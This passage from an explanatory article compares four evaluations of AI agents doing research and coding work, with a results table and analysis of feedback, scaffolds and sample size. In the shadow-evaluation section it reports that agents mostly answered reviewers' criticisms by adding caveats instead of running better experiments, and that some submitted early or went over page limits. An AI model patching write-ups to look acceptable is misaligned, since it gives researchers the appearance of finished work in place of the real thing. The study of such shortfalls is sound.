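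Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to get reviews from other AI systems. In dozens of rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents needed to run better experiments, but they mostly responded by adding caveats to the text.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Either bias could have lowered the scores, but probably not enough to turn good papers into clear rejections. One reviewer gave the personas paper 3 out of 4 for originality, which doesn't suggest blanket hostility to AI-written work. Kirgis and colleagues released material from the study so that other experts could judge for themselves, but withheld one of the agents' papers and its detailed logs because the original paper was still private.

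### Length, goals, feedback and graders

The four tests differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| Test | Human work | Goal | Feedback during the work | Grader | Best result described above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCode | Weeks to months for the hardest programs | Match the original's output exactly | Results of individual tests | A program | 56% at launch |
| Epoch AI's own tasks | Varied, including charts and short articles | Meet the standard for an employee | Depends on the task | Epoch AI, using its criteria for staff | 65% of criteria in October, with no acceptable submission |
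| InnovationEval | A published research project | Beat an existing training method | Scores from training runs | Measured scores, with a human check | 15% of the human gain for a model that didn't know the answer |
| Shadow evaluations | Months | Answer an open question well enough to publish | Experiments and AI reviews | The original researchers | Both papers rejected |

The time a task takes a person explains very little by itself about whether agents can do it. Agents built a copy of gotree that passed all but one test, work that would take a person at least two weeks, but they did poorly at making a single graphic. Human time may still matter within one kind of work, as it seems to in MirrorCode, where models fail to rebuild the most complex programs.

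A clear goal helps, but it isn't enough. InnovationEval gave agents a number to improve, and they hardly improved it. Human grading can't explain that result, because the scores would have been low whatever anyone thought of the write-ups. It probably does explain some of the other differences. Both agents in the shadow evaluations might have passed if a program had only checked whether they ran their experiments and produced a paper.

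An explanation based on feedback fits the results better. When a MirrorCode agent fails a test, it can see which command gave the wrong output, change the code and run the test again. A disappointing training run gives a noisy score that doesn't show whether the cause was the idea, the code or bad luck. The agents in the shadow evaluations could get reviews easily, but no small repair would have satisfied the reviewers. The speed of feedback therefore seems to matter less than whether it leads to a manageable next step.

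Work by the AI company Prime Intellect supports this. Its agents tried to train a small language model more efficiently, a task with a clear score and a feedback loop. Kirgis and colleagues list a Prime Intellect project of this kind as one where agents beat the human baseline. But in the company's experiments with newer models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the best solutions combined techniques similar to those in the published research. Agents can apparently make real progress in AI research when they can keep testing small changes, even without the kind of idea that InnovationEval tested for.

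This explanation is tentative because the four tests also used different models, and Epoch AI was involved in three of them. Epoch AI could test the effect of feedback more directly by running MirrorCode with all its tests hidden from the agents. The programs and the final standard would stay the same, but agents would have to decide what to check.

The samples are also small. An agent that could write an acceptable paper 30% of the time would still fail twice in a row about half the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, two failures rule out only success rates above about 78%. The detailed account of what went wrong is therefore more informative than the two rejections themselves.

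Better scaffolds might improve the results. Epoch AI uses a simple one for MirrorCode, while Sumner corrected the Bun agents' instructions whenever something went wrong. Kirgis and colleagues did trial runs with several models before choosing Opus 4.8, and repeated one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. That run had nearly all the same faults, so OpenClaw was probably not the main problem. Some faults look easy to correct, since a scaffold could stop an agent from submitting early or going over the page limit. It would be harder to make an agent abandon a weak experiment and design a better one. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with improved scaffolds and newer models, including Fable 5.
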